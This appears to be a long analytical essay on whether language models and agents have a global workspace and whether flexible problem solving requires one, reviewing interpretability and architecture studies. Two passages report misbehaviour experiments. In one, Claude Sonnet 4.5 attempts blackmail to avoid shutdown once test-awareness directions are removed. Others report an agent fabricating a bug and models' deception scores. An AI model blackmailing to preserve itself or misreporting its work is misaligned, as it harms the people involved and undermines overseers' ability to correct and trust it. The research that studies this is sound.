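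The most flexible step in the example also took place inside the model. The software brought five relevant sentences together, but the model detected the conflict between them and proposed a different dinner. The agent's flexibility may therefore come from the model's internal processing.

The language model's own processing may also have a workspace. An agent that runs on Claude would then have two candidate workspaces, its program's list of selected items and the J-space within every forward pass. Albantakis points out that global workspace theory has no principle for deciding between nested or overlapping workspaces. People who agreed that a workspace explained the agent's success could therefore still disagree about which workspace it was.

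### Whether the limit of 50 items does any work

The number 50 is only an example, and a programmer could easily change it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini do not think the workspace needs a maximum size. Their second condition limits only how much can enter at a time, so a workspace could admit 50 items per round and never discard any. For readers who want a limit on total size, they suggest ranking old and new contents together and keeping the top 50.

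If the agent did just as well with a limit of 5,000, the competition would contribute nothing to its problem solving. A tight limit could still be useful if models work better with a short, relevant text than with a long one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) offers some support for this, reporting that a fuller context window can slightly impair performance. But such a benefit would support only the efficiency claim.

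Dropping the limit also makes the claim that flexible problem solving needs a workspace closer to trivially true, since a workspace would then be little more than a team's shared folder.

### A workspace made of five neurons

Simple systems may meet the other conditions as well. Albantakis discusses a network, proposed by Doerig and colleagues in 2020, in which two peripheral neurons connect to a small recurrent workspace. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a similar network with five neurons. Two respond to different inputs and serve as perception modules. A third controls entry to the workspace, a fourth processes what enters and sends the result back to the first two, and a fifth moves a robotic limb. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini admit that this network might nearly satisfy their conditions and that adding a few more neurons might satisfy them completely. It is hard to believe that such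 a network would be conscious.

Supporters of the theory could add a requirement, such as a minimum size or a living brain. Albantakis considers this unscientific if the requirement explains nothing and only serves to avoid an uncomfortable result. She argues that if a theory gives sufficient conditions for consciousness, its supporters should accept what those conditions imply about simple systems.

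Goldstein and his co-author are more open to adding a requirement if there are independent reasons for it. Perhaps a conscious system must be able to think, act as an agent or distinguish the changes it causes from other changes in the world. Five neurons could hardly think or act as an agent, but a language agent arguably can, and a designer could give it the third ability by having it keep a list of the effects of its actions. This is a reasonable defence of their conclusion about language agents, but if any such requirement is correct, their original four conditions are not sufficient.

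A network of five neurons could not plan a dinner, even if it had a workspace. This doesn't refute the claim that flexible problem solving needs a workspace, since that claim doesn't imply that every system with a workspace is flexible. But if a workspace can be that simple, finding one in a capable agent is less informative, because the agent's abilities may come almost entirely from something else.

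### How far the theory reaches beyond people

The tiny network is a problem only if the theory applies to it. *The search for invertebrate consciousness* (Birch, 2020) distinguishes a cautious reading of global workspace theory from an ambitious one. On the cautious reading, the theory explains only what separates conscious from unconscious states in healthy adult humans, so it has no implications for bees, infants or language agents. On the ambitious reading, entering a global workspace makes a representation conscious in any system that has one. The case for conscious language agents depends on the ambitious reading.

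Birch objects to the ambitious reading because nobody knows how much of the human broadcast network is essential. Suppose a person loses the system that lets her report what she sees, and then the one that lets her think about other people's minds. Her workspace now reaches fewer systems, but the theory does not specify when it stops being global. Very simple robots would be conscious if any broadcast network were enough, and no nonhuman animal would be if the full human network were necessary. Studies of healthy adults cannot settle how much of the network is essential, because those adults all have the full network.

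The fourth condition doesn't specify how many modules count as "sufficiently many". In the proposed agent, two of the three modules receive what the workspace broadcasts, and the theory provides no basis for deciding whether two is enough. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini respond to a related objection by noting that people can always doubt whether a theory applies outside the context in which researchers developed it. That is true, but it doesn't settle how many modules an agent needs.

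Schwitzgebel (2026) argues in *AI and Consciousness* that even if the contents of the workspace and consciousness matched perfectly in every vertebrate, this would not show that they match in all possible systems. Showing this would take either a conceptual argument, which he thinks is unlikely to succeed, or evidence from very different kinds of minds, which would be hard to interpret without already assuming a theory.

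Schwitzgebel is not convinced that consciousness and broadcast match in people either. Someone may constantly feel her shoes without that feeling being widely available to the rest of her mind. Or a speaker's wish to impress her colleagues may shape her whole talk without being in her consciousness from moment to moment. He also suggests that partial broadcast could be common in unfamiliar architectures, even if it is rare in the human brain. An agent's program could easily work this way, sending one result to the planner and another to long-term memory, but nothing to every module.

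The necessity claim has some of the same problems, but it is easier to test than a claim about experience. Researchers can change an agent's software and see whether it still wins an unfamiliar game, whereas nobody can check directly whether it feels anything.

### The same model in two harnesses

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares runs of the same model on the same unpublished games with two different harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward whatever notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and to condense the conversation when it becomes too long, which is called compaction.

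| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. For the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49 percent fewer tokens with the adapter.

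In July, OpenAI had offered an explanation for why an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did surprisingly badly on these games. The official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The model still had its recent moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again before each action. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent. OpenAI has an interest in blaming a low score on the test, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support its explanation.

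The software around a model can therefore greatly affect how well it solves unfamiliar problems. But the adapter only lets one model use more of its own earlier work. It does not add specialised modules, make their contents compete or broadcast the winners. In games whose rules the player has to discover, almost any system, with or without a workspace, would benefit from remembering what it had learned.

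The Standard harness is arguably the more workspace-like of the two, because the model has to select what to carry forward. Astra invented a compact shorthand for this, and one note fitted the turn number and the player's position, direction and load into a single line. But Astra scored much higher when it did not have to rely on such notes. This is some evidence against the idea that a tight bottleneck helps in these games. It isn't conclusive, because compaction also selects information and ARC Prize changed both features together. The result also doesn't count against a workspace inside the model, since any such workspace would be present with either harness.

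The model clearly matters as well as the harness. TNW notes that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent with the Standard harness, 55 points less than Astra's best score with it. Changing the harness while keeping Astra raised the best score by 37 points, to 99.9 percent. These two gains are hard to compare because the second was limited by the maximum score.

In a separate test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code. For a maze game with guards, the model wrote one program for finding a route, another for combat and a third for predicting the guards' patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Because these programs do different jobs, they are better candidates for modules than several copies of one model. But they don't require a workspace, since the model can run one program and pass its output directly to the next. To find out whether a workspace helps,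 researchers would have to give two agents the same information and modules, but make the information compete for space in a limited, shared store in only one of them.

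## What changes when a workspace is removed or added

Researchers can delete the contents of a candidate workspace from a trained model and see which abilities fail, or build a workspace into a network and compare it with networks that have none. Both methods test a workspace more directly than comparing harnesses does. The largest deletion experiments target the J-space, the small set of internal representations that Claude models are ready to put into words.

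### Deleting the J-space

The coordinate swaps exchanged one concept for another. In a broader test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues removed whatever the J-space happened to contain. At every token position, they found the ten most active lens vectors and deleted the residual stream's component along each of them. If v is a lens vector of length 1, this changes the stream h to

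new h = h − (h · v)v,

where h · v means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the products. For example, let h be (3, 1, 2) and let the vector for "spider" be (0.6, 0.8, 0). Then h · v is 2.6, and the deletion leaves (1.44, −1.08, 2), which has no component along "spider". The researchers did this in every layer of a chosen band, so later layers in the band could not restore the concept.

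Lens vectors make the model more likely to say particular words, so such a deletion could make a model that was about to answer "eight" fail only because it had lost the direction for saying "eight". To prevent this, the researchers first ran the model normally and spared the directions for the ten most likely next tokens. They tested light, medium and heavy deletions, which covered different ranges of layers. For comparison, they also deleted random directions across the medium range.

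Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers nearly all of the two-step prompts correctly, such as the one about the legs of the animal that spins webs. Under heavy deletion, its accuracy fell almost to zero. The same procedure disturbed its predictions of ordinary text much less. The predictions that did change often depended on something the text implied but did not state, such as the nationality of the botanist behind a species name or the historical setting of a speech. After the deletion, the model still wrote fluent but more generic text.

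This contrast between tasks is more informative than the comparison with random directions. On average, ten random directions in a stream of 12,288 numbers account for less than 0.1 percent of its variance, while the J-space can account for up to 10 percent. Deleting random directions is therefore a weak control unless researchers match the size of the change. But if deleting the J-space only did general damage, ordinary prediction should have worsened about as much as two-step reasoning.

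### Which of 14 tasks suffer

Gurnee and colleagues then tried the deletion on 14 tasks and used the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, with its J-space intact, as a reference.

| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even under heavy deletion | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, judging sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English |
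| Score falls well below intact Haiku 4.5 | Decoding a simple cipher, completing analogies, summarising, answering trivia questions, two-step reasoning, translating, writing sonnets |
| Depends on how the model answers | School mathematics problems, which resist deletion much better with written steps than with direct answers |

The table broadly fits the idea that a workspace matters for combining things in unpractised ways, but not for routine tasks. Completing an analogy requires the model to find a relation and apply it elsewhere, while judging sentiment requires only a familiar classification. Trivia and translation fit less well, because a trivia question may need only one remembered fact, and a language model has probably had more practice at translating than any human translator.

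The form of the answer may explain part of the pattern. In the five tasks where performance held up, the model could pick an option, give a short label or copy words from a passage. In most of the others, it had to produce the words itself. The researchers did not delete the words most likely to come next, but a model that is translating also prepares words several tokens ahead, which the deletion could remove.

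This explanation can't account for everything, because performance on two-step prompts fell sharply even though they need only a short answer. The deletion also harmed written solutions to mathematics problems less than direct answers, although the written solutions are much longer, presumably because the model can use the text for some of what it would otherwise do in the J-space. A model that depends on its J-space to answer a problem directly can therefore largely do without it when allowed to write out the solution.

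### Deleting one concept or the heads that carry it

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues resembles laboratory tests of conscious access. Persaud and Cowey's patient with blindsight tended to name a target's location even when he was supposed to avoid it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that implied a concept without naming it, such as a description of a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a climb up an iron tower. The model had to name either the implied country or a different one. The researchers then deleted the lens vector for the implied concept, here "France", from either the early or the late layers of the workspace band.

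Deleting the representation in the late layers made the model less likely to say "France" whether it was told to name France or to avoid it, as expected so close to the output. Deleting it in the early layers barely affected how well the model named France when told to, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when told not to. The model apparently needs the early representation to hold back the obvious answer but not to give it. This fits the theory's claim that overriding a primed response requires a workspace.

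The fivefold rise starts from a low level. The researchers used only 63 items, and on each one the intact model had at most a 0.15 probability of saying the forbidden word. Almost any disturbance looks harmful when the items are chosen because the model does well on them, so the researchers also suppressed the vector for another concept in the same category by an equal amount. This had a much smaller effect, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

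Deletions can also change what a model decides to do. In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant with access to a company's email and learns that an executive who is having an affair intends to shut it down. In 180 runs, the intact model never attempted blackmail, and in 71 percent of them it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. Deleting the lens vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation" reduced that share to 3 percent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still refused in most runs, often for ethical reasons, so its belief that the scenario was artificial was only one influence on its behaviour.

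Gurnee and colleagues also switched off the "broadcast heads", which seem to relay J-space contents between token positions. For comparison, they switched off five random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers.

Switching off the broadcast heads reduced how often the model reported a concept the researchers had planted, from 54 to 9 percent, but switching off random heads did not. In the layers where the broadcast heads mattered most, 67 percent of the 25 strongest lens tokens remained in place without them, compared with 86 percent without the random heads. Switching off the broadcast heads changed the model's most likely next word at only 5 percent of positions, compared with 2 percent for the random heads.

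This control is strong because it uses components of the same kind at the same depth. But the researchers had chosen the heads for their ability to copy lens vectors, and the planted concept was itself a lens vector, so it is unsurprising that the concept failed to reach the part of the text where the model had to report it. The experiment confirms that these heads matter for reporting a concept, but provides little evidence about whether the model needs them to solve problems.

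Removing the ten strongest J-space contents from the first third of the band also made Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 narrate their stream of consciousness in a more detached, mechanical style. Other disturbances of the same size had little effect. The style also changed when the models described someone else's experience, such as waiting by the phone for dreaded news, so the result concerns how they write about experience in general and does not show whether they have any themselves.

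In one experiment, researchers added contents to Haiku 4.5's J-space through training and then removed them. They trained the model to write an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted its work and asked for one. In later tests, words such as "ethical" and "truth" appeared in its J-space even though nobody asked for a reflection. The model also became more honest in progress reports about work in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. On a scale where 1 means presenting the fabrication as real, its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Deleting 176 lens vectors for ethical and reflective words raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the original model's score at 0.25.

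On a second test of honesty, training reduced the average deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and deletion raised it to only 0.23. Deletion also raised the original model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so its effect was not limited to reversing the new training. The two tests suggest that J-space contents can guide behaviour without appearing in the text, though other representations contribute too.

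### A synergistic core in the middle layers

The J-space experiments start from representations that lead to words. In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) looked for components that integrate information, whether or not that information leads to words. They measured synergy, the information that two sources provide together but neither provides alone.

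Suppose the dinner host puts two plates on the table, one of which contains nuts, and the guest with the allergy takes one at random. Knowing which plate contains nuts does not tell us whether she is safe, and neither does knowing which plate she took. Knowing both settles the question:

information from the first fact alone = 0 bits,
information from the second fact alone = 0 bits,
information from both = 1 bit.

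That one bit is synergistic. If two friends both saw which plate she took, their information about her choice is redundant, because either friend could tell us.

The researchers had models write 100-token responses to prompts from six categories of cognitive task, and recorded the size of every attention head's output at each token. They calculated how much synergistic and redundant information each pair of heads carried over time, and ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant. In models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, the most synergistic heads were in the middle layers, and the early and late layers were mostly redundant. DeepSeek V2 Lite, a mixture-of-experts model, showed the same pattern when the researchers compared its experts instead of its attention heads.

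Luppi and colleagues had found a comparable division in the human brain, with a synergistic core in regions that some researchers associate with a global workspace. In the language models, this pattern comes from training. Pythia-1B, whose developers saved copies at many stages of training, lacked it at first and developed it gradually.

Switching off heads or experts in order of synergy changed the models' output more than switching them off in random order. Adding random noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also lowered accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to randomly chosen heads. Accuracy fell least when the noise was added to the most redundant heads.

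*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) describes the synergistic core as causally necessary, and says that disturbance destroys synergistic information abruptly but degrades redundant codes gradually. Some of this difference follows from the definitions. If two heads carry the same fact, the model keeps the fact after losing one of them, but if the fact depends on both, losing either destroys it. The test also partly compares layers at different depths, because most of the synergistic heads are in the middle layers. Comparing them with less synergistic heads in the same layers would show whether synergy matters independently of depth.

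Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues also tried to improve Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, by training only the more synergistic half of its heads, the more redundant half or a random half. With reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, training the synergistic half produced the largest gains. These exceeded the gains from training random heads by about 1.4 times the typical spread between runs, and the gains from training redundant heads by about 5 times that spread. When the model learned by imitating worked solutions, the choice of heads made no significant difference.

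The experiment had only five runs of each kind, and a small spread between runs can make a modest gain in accuracy look large on this scale. It also changed which existing heads could learn, rather than adding a workspace. Synergy can occur without a limited store or a broadcast, and the sizes of the heads' outputs do not show what information the heads exchange. The overlap with the J-space's layers is suggestive, but it might only mean that both methods find where the model does most of its abstract processing.

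### Why a damaged model cannot show that a workspace is necessary

If a model loses an ability when researchers delete some of its parts, this shows that the model was using those parts, but not that every system with the ability needs them. The J-space was always available to the later layers of Sonnet 4.5 during training, so training did not push them to learn to work without it.

Removing the J-space from a trained model can show that the model relies on it, but not that two-step reasoning requires one. Similarly, if the dinner host keeps all her recipes in a notebook and loses it just before dinner, the meal will probably suffer, but a host who never owned a notebook might have memorised her recipes. A better test would be to train a model from the start in a way that prevents it from forming a J-space, then see whether it learns two-step reasoning by some other route.

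Deletion can also mislead in the opposite direction, because redundant routes can make a part look irrelevant even if the model normally uses it.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* suggests that the features proposed in theories of consciousness closely overlap with those that general intelligence needs, but calls this speculative and contested. Removing these features from a network cannot by itself confirm that intelligence needs them. Adding a workspace to a network that lacks one tests more directly whether a workspace helps, provided the comparison network has the same resources.

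### A network that adds by counting

Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen (2025), in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace*, built a small network that adds numbers by counting, as young children do. It has three modules. The first takes in one of the numbers, the second adds 1 to whatever is in the workspace, and the third gives the answer. A controller called the router learns when to open each module's gate. At each step,

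workspace = g₁ × input + g₂ × increment + g₃ × output,

where the three gate values add up to 1. To add 4 to 3, the router should open the input gate once, which puts 3 in the workspace. It should then open the increment gate four times, which gives 4, 5, 6 and 7, and finally open the output gate. The network gives only the last digit of a sum, so adding 9 to 3 should give 2.

In the simplest version, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen designed the three modules by hand and trained only the router, which learned the right sequence for all 90 combinations of numbers. In a second version, the network read handwritten digits and also had to learn how to add 1. It reached 90.0 percent accuracy on new images.

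This second version reused training methods from Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen (2023), *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace*. The network in that paper had a single, limited representation that could link images with other kinds of data and be broadcast for further use, but it left out several other features of global workspace theory.

To see whether the workspace helped with unfamiliar problems, Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen kept some numbers out of training. For example, a network might practise adding numbers from 1 to 7 and then have to add 9. They compared the workspace network with a small transformer and with an LSTM, a recurrent network that carries a running summary from step to step. The workspace network did significantly better in every condition except the one where the networks practised adding numbers from 1 to 7 and then had to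 add 8.

Its internal states also changed step by step as it counted, and larger additions took proportionally longer. The other two networks went almost directly to an answer, as if they had memorised the sums. They could handle some new numbers, but did worse the further those numbers were from the ones they were trained on.

Extra parameters can't explain the advantage, because the workspace network had fewer than the transformer or the LSTM. A rough calculation from the listed layer sizes gives about 70,000 for its router, 150,000 for the transformer and 270,000 for the LSTM. A bottleneck is also unlikely to explain it, because in this version a digit takes up ten numbers in the workspace, the same as in the modules.

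Broadcast is also limited. The increment and output modules read from the workspace, but the input module receives nothing from it. The router receives the number to add but not the workspace's contents, so it cannot use the last result to choose the next step. Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen suggest letting it do so in future versions.

The advantage most likely comes from the increment module. The comparison used the version with hand-designed modules, so the workspace network could add 1 to any digit perfectly from the start. It only had to learn how many times to repeat the operation, while the LSTM and the transformer had to learn addition itself. The result is still evidence that repeating a known operation generalises better than memorising sums. A test of whether the workspace contributed anything further would need to give the LSTM or the transformer the same increment operation without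 a shared store.

### Whether modules combine information or pass on an answer

Even when a network needs its workspace to answer correctly, the receiving module may not be reasoning. Another module could have worked out the whole answer and sent it through the workspace. In *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, Diaoxuan He and Linqian Wu devised a test to distinguish a module that reasons from one that only receives the answer.

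Suppose one module stores who has each object and another stores where each person is. Locating the football requires information from both. In the first situation, Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the second, Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. The researchers run the network on the first situation but replace the first module's message with the one it sent in the second. The network's answer shows what the receiving module does with the message.

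| Answer after the replacement | What the receiving module does |
|---|---|
| Room | Ignores the new message |
| Kitchen | Passes on an answer worked out elsewhere |
| Hospital | Learns that Bill has the football and looks up Bill in its own memory |

The two researchers first checked the test on small networks they had designed either to pass on answers or to combine information, and it was right in all 4,096 cases. They then applied it to AFGW, a language model with 6.9 million parameters and four modules, two of which have memories like those in the example. Before producing each word, AFGW goes through four rounds. In each round the modules write messages, the messages compete for weight, and every module receives the resulting mixture. The model learned which messages to send using only the correct final answers as training feedback.

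Four trained versions correctly answered 98 percent of new questions that required both memories. Switching off the workspace reduced this by 69 to 78 percentage points, but reduced accuracy on questions that required only one memory by at most 2.3 points. Without the workspace, the models scored about 20 to 30 percent on the two-memory questions, while the best possible guesser with access to only the receiving module's memory would have scored about 47 to 53 percent. Much of the loss therefore occurred because the models had not been trained to work without the workspace, so such losses exaggerate how much a task requires one.

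When the researchers replaced the message, the models gave the combined answer, "hospital" in the example, in 97 percent of cases, compared with 0.4 percent when the message was unchanged. When the researchers kept the new message but restored the receiving module's original memory queries, the original answer returned in 2,047 of 2,048 cases. Changing only the queries reproduced the new message's effect equally often. The new message therefore worked by changing what the module looked up, much as "no nuts" redirects the host's search through her memory for recipes.

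This is strong evidence that a workspace can support the kind of combination the theory describes. In a separate version with three receiving modules, all three combined a single message with their own different memories in 84 percent of cases. But the main result also held when the researchers gave every message the same fixed weight, and when modules communicated point to point instead of through a broadcast. The modules must be able to communicate to combine the two facts, but the task does not require broadcast or competition between messages. Broadcast may still make it easier to send one message to many modules.

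Whether a trained network uses its workspace this way also depends on what else it can do. Two networks that differed only in their training data were equally accurate and responded the same way to deletion, but one learned to pass on answers and the other to combine information. In another design, one module could read all the records, and the network barely used its broadcast. A further version had a second route between the modules. Switching off its workspace did little harm, but replacing a message showed that the network normally used the workspace.

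AFGW's modules need to communicate because, by design, each receives only some of the facts. The result therefore supports only the brain-like claim. A standard transformer is closer to the network in which one module reads everything, because its attention can reach every earlier part of the text. The J-space experiments suggest that it develops a shared store anyway, perhaps because a common format is convenient, as Nanda proposes.

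## What the models' success can prove about necessity

Only a flexible system without a global workspace would contradict the universal claim that flexible problem solving always requires one. Inflexible systems are consistent with the claim whether or not they have a workspace, and so are flexible systems that have one.

A single system that solves problems flexibly without a global workspace would refute the claim that flexible problem solving needs one. A flexible system with a workspace supports the claim only weakly, because it also fits the view that workspaces are useful but not necessary. In the same way, meeting more good cooks who use gas stoves can't prove that good cooking requires gas, but one excellent meal from an electric stove would prove that it doesn't.

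This affects which experiments are worth doing. Researchers can look for a workspace in a flexible system, as Gurnee and colleagues did in Claude, or they can test whether a system without a workspace is flexible. He and Wu ran something like the second kind of test on a small scale. Their modules combined two facts just as well when they sent messages point to point as when they broadcast them. Their task, locating a football, is too narrow to count as flexible problem solving, but the same experiment with more varied tasks could produce a counterexample to the claim that flexibility requires a workspace.

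In practice, nobody can be certain that a model is flexible or that it has no workspace. Researchers can miss a workspace that is there or mistake something else for one, so their results should only change how likely it seems that flexible problem solving needs a workspace.

### How much a search should change the odds

Palminteri and Wu (2026), in *Beyond computational equivalence*, use Bayes' rule to describe how scientists infer a hidden process from what they can observe. The same rule applies here. Let C mean that the universal claim is true, and F that researchers who search a flexible model find a workspace. Then

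P(C given F) = P(F given C) × P(C) / P(F).

Suppose someone gives the claim a 50 percent chance before the search. If the claim is true, the model must have a workspace, and the search finds it with a probability of 0.9. If the claim is false, the search still reports a workspace with a probability of 0.6. These numbers are only illustrative. They give

P(F) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75,
P(C given F) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60,
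P(C given no F) = 0.05 / 0.25 = 0.20.

Finding a workspace therefore raises the claim's probability from 50 to 60 percent, while not finding one lowers it to 20 percent. Finding one has less effect because it was likely whether or not the claim was true.

If the search never missed a workspace, the 0.9 would become 1 and a failed search would reduce the probability to zero, which would be a logical refutation. If the search found only 70 percent of real workspaces, a failure would lower the probability only to 43 percent.

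The effect of a successful search depends heavily on the 0.6:

| Chance of reporting a workspace if the claim is false | Claim's probability after a successful search | Claim's probability after a failed search |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 13% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 53% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% |

In the last row, the search reports a workspace equally often whether the claim is true or false, so its result is not evidence either way. Palminteri and Wu make a similar point about fluent conversation. It once seemed strong evidence of consciousness because only conscious beings could converse, but it became weaker evidence once developers could train machines to do so.

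Experts would probably have disagreed about this number before the J-space research. In February 2026, Palminteri and Wu wrote that a workspace "could hardly be implemented" in language models, because the models do not integrate several senses. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long say that neither they nor the Anthropic team expected the results, but Nanda already suspected that models had some kind of shared working memory. For anyone who shared his expectation, finding such a memory is weak evidence about whether flexible problem solving requires a full workspace.

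The 0.6 could be high because capable models often develop a workspace they don't need, or because researchers apply the word "workspace" too loosely.

### Whether training converges on a workspace

Dehaene and Naccache suggest that brains and machines may converge on a workspace because it is a general solution to flexible processing. They are struck that nobody designed the J-space. A transformer starts with no division between modules and a workspace, and its training does not explicitly encourage one. Dehaene and colleagues also point out that the workspace already exists in the base model, before developers train it to act as an assistant, so learning to predict text was apparently enough to produce it.

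If they are right, a workspace is useful and training can discover it. But this makes finding one weaker evidence of necessity, because researchers should expect to find workspaces in capable models even if other designs would work. If convergence raises the 0.6 to 0.8, finding a workspace increases the claim's probability by only 3 percentage points. Similarly, octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes independently, which suggests that the design is good, but insects see with compound eyes.

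It is also doubtful that brains and language models arrived at a workspace independently. The models learn from text written by people, whose deliberate reasoning passes through a workspace if the theory is right. Learning to predict that text might lead a model to copy the organisation of the reasoning that produced it. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long mention another possibility, that accessible representations are a by-product of other useful abilities and bring no benefit of their own.

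Comparing different architectures can help separate these explanations. In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid (2026) ran the same tests on three models. Qwen 3.6 27B is a standard transformer with 64 layers. Ouro-2.6B runs its 48 layers four times with the same weights. Huginn has two opening layers, a four-layer core that the researchers ran 16 times, and two closing layers. Wang and Reid treated each repetition as a separate layer so they could use the Jacobian lens throughout.

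Wang and Reid conclude that a workspace forms in the repeated part of both looped models, but that the two models maintain its contents differently. On a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", they could use the lens to track the idea of Italy within one of Ouro's loops but not from one loop to the next, although Italy was present in both loops. They attribute this to Ouro's training, which rewards a readable prediction at the end of every loop. Each loop seems to convert its conclusions into a form close to words, and the next loop converts them back.

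Huginn's training has no such requirement, yet its contents persist through all 16 repetitions because it receives the input again each time and recomputes them rather than storing them. Huginn could put its own intermediate results into words in 98 percent of cases, but it did not report a planted concept in any of 97 attempts, whereas Ouro could report planted concepts. If a workspace must make its contents available for report regardless of how they got there, Huginn only partly meets that standard.

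These results, from a group outside Anthropic, suggest that a workspace-like structure can form whether or not each layer has its own weights. But all three models are transformers trained on human text, so the evidence for convergence comes from one family of designs. The looped models are also small.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) extends the lens to Mamba, the attention-free design that Rahbar also tested. Mamba can keep information in its running summary of the text as well as in its residual stream, so the method fits separate lenses to the summary. One lens includes effects that pass through later versions of the summary, while a control includes only effects through the current output. Another control shuffles the summary's numbers to check that the lens depends on what each number represents, not just on how many there are.

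Mamba is a more demanding test because its architecture differs more from the standard transformer, but Mamba language models also learn from text. Better evidence for convergence would come from systems that have never seen human language, such as agents that learn many different games only by playing them. Researchers would need to apply the same test to every system and include designs in which a workspace is hard to form. They could also save copies of each system during training to see whether flexibility appears when the workspace does.

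If the flexible systems kept developing workspaces and equally trained but inflexible ones did not, it would be unlikely that the workspaces were copied from people. That would be good evidence that a workspace is a general solution. To support the claim that a workspace is necessary, researchers would also have to show that systems stay inflexible when their design prevents one from forming.

### Whether a search can fail

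This reasoning assumes that researchers would accept a negative result. The consciousness researcher Erik Hoel challenges that assumption in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, a July 2026 essay in The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that the J-space researchers reduce the workspace to reportability by dropping most of the requirements that do not naturally accompany reportability, such as modules and recurrent loops.

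Hoel describes each structural finding in plainer terms. What the researchers call ignition might just be the model settling on one reading of an ambiguous prompt. Broadcast might mean only that later layers are more likely to use information that the model is disposed to report.

He calls the underlying problem "strict dependency". It arises when a theory's predictions come from the same source as the observations meant to test them. If consciousness just is the availability of information for report, and researchers also use reports to decide what is conscious, the theory's predictions will always match the observations.

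A reader's comment on The Intrinsic Perspective objects that this argument would also make "water is H2O" unscientific. Chemists could have discovered that H2O lacks the properties of water. Similarly, Gurnee and colleagues could have found that reportable representations had no limit on capacity and no effect on reasoning.

Hoel's charge is about consciousness and has less force against a claim about problem solving. Researchers can measure flexibility by testing whether a model wins unfamiliar games, and look for a workspace by examining the model's internal processing, so they could find one without the other. The problem returns only if someone sees a model succeed and then calls whatever made it succeed a "workspace."

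The way researchers draw the workspace's boundaries gives some evidence of such flexibility. Gurnee and colleagues leave the final layers out of the workspace but acknowledge that this boundary was "somewhat post-hoc" and that they had no principled definition behind it.

Hoel considers the division into early, workspace and output layers one of the more testable parts of the research, because it is not entirely an artifact of the lens. Gurnee and colleagues showed sharp divisions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but Hoel cites an early analysis by someone at the AI company Prime Intellect in which open models lacked them. If a workspace requires sharp divisions, the many open models that can reason in several steps would be counterexamples to the universal claim.

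Hoel does not rely heavily on this analysis, which is not an exact replication. Global workspace theory does not require sharp boundaries between layers, and Wang and Reid found four workspace bands in Ouro instead of one. So it is reasonable to say that a model can have a workspace without this pattern, but defenders should have said so before anyone looked at the other models.

Another commenter on the essay, who identifies as an AI researcher, argues that the word "workspace" adds no predictions. In this reader's view, any network that has to chain steps efficiently should keep intermediate values in a readable form and reuse them, and only sharp ignition would distinguish a workspace from such a network. The point about reuse is close to Nanda's argument for a working memory. Nanda thinks the workspace hypothesis did make useful predictions about the lens, but warns that it is easy to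 read too much into an explanation that comes after the results.

Dehaene and Naccache proposed several experiments in advance, which makes the results more informative. One was a counterpart to trace conditioning, in which people need awareness to connect two events across a gap. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic suggested testing this with sequences in which the first word determines the last and the number of distracting words between them varies. For example, a sequence that starts with "violin" always ends with "river". In preliminary results, deleting the J-space impaired the model's completions across longer gaps but not when there was no gap.

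Dehaene and Naccache expected this difference because of the theory. Efficient reuse does not clearly predict it, since attention can reach a distant word as directly as a nearby one. However, longer sequences may be harder, which would make performance on them more vulnerable to any damage. Comparing the results with those from an equally difficult task that has no gap would help rule this out.

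They also proposed a test with sequences such as AAAAB. Even people who are asleep or in a coma can learn which sound usually follows another, but Dehaene and colleagues hold that learning the pattern of the whole sequence requires consciousness. If the J-space is a workspace, deleting it should impair a model's ability to learn the whole pattern much more than its ability to learn which item usually follows another.

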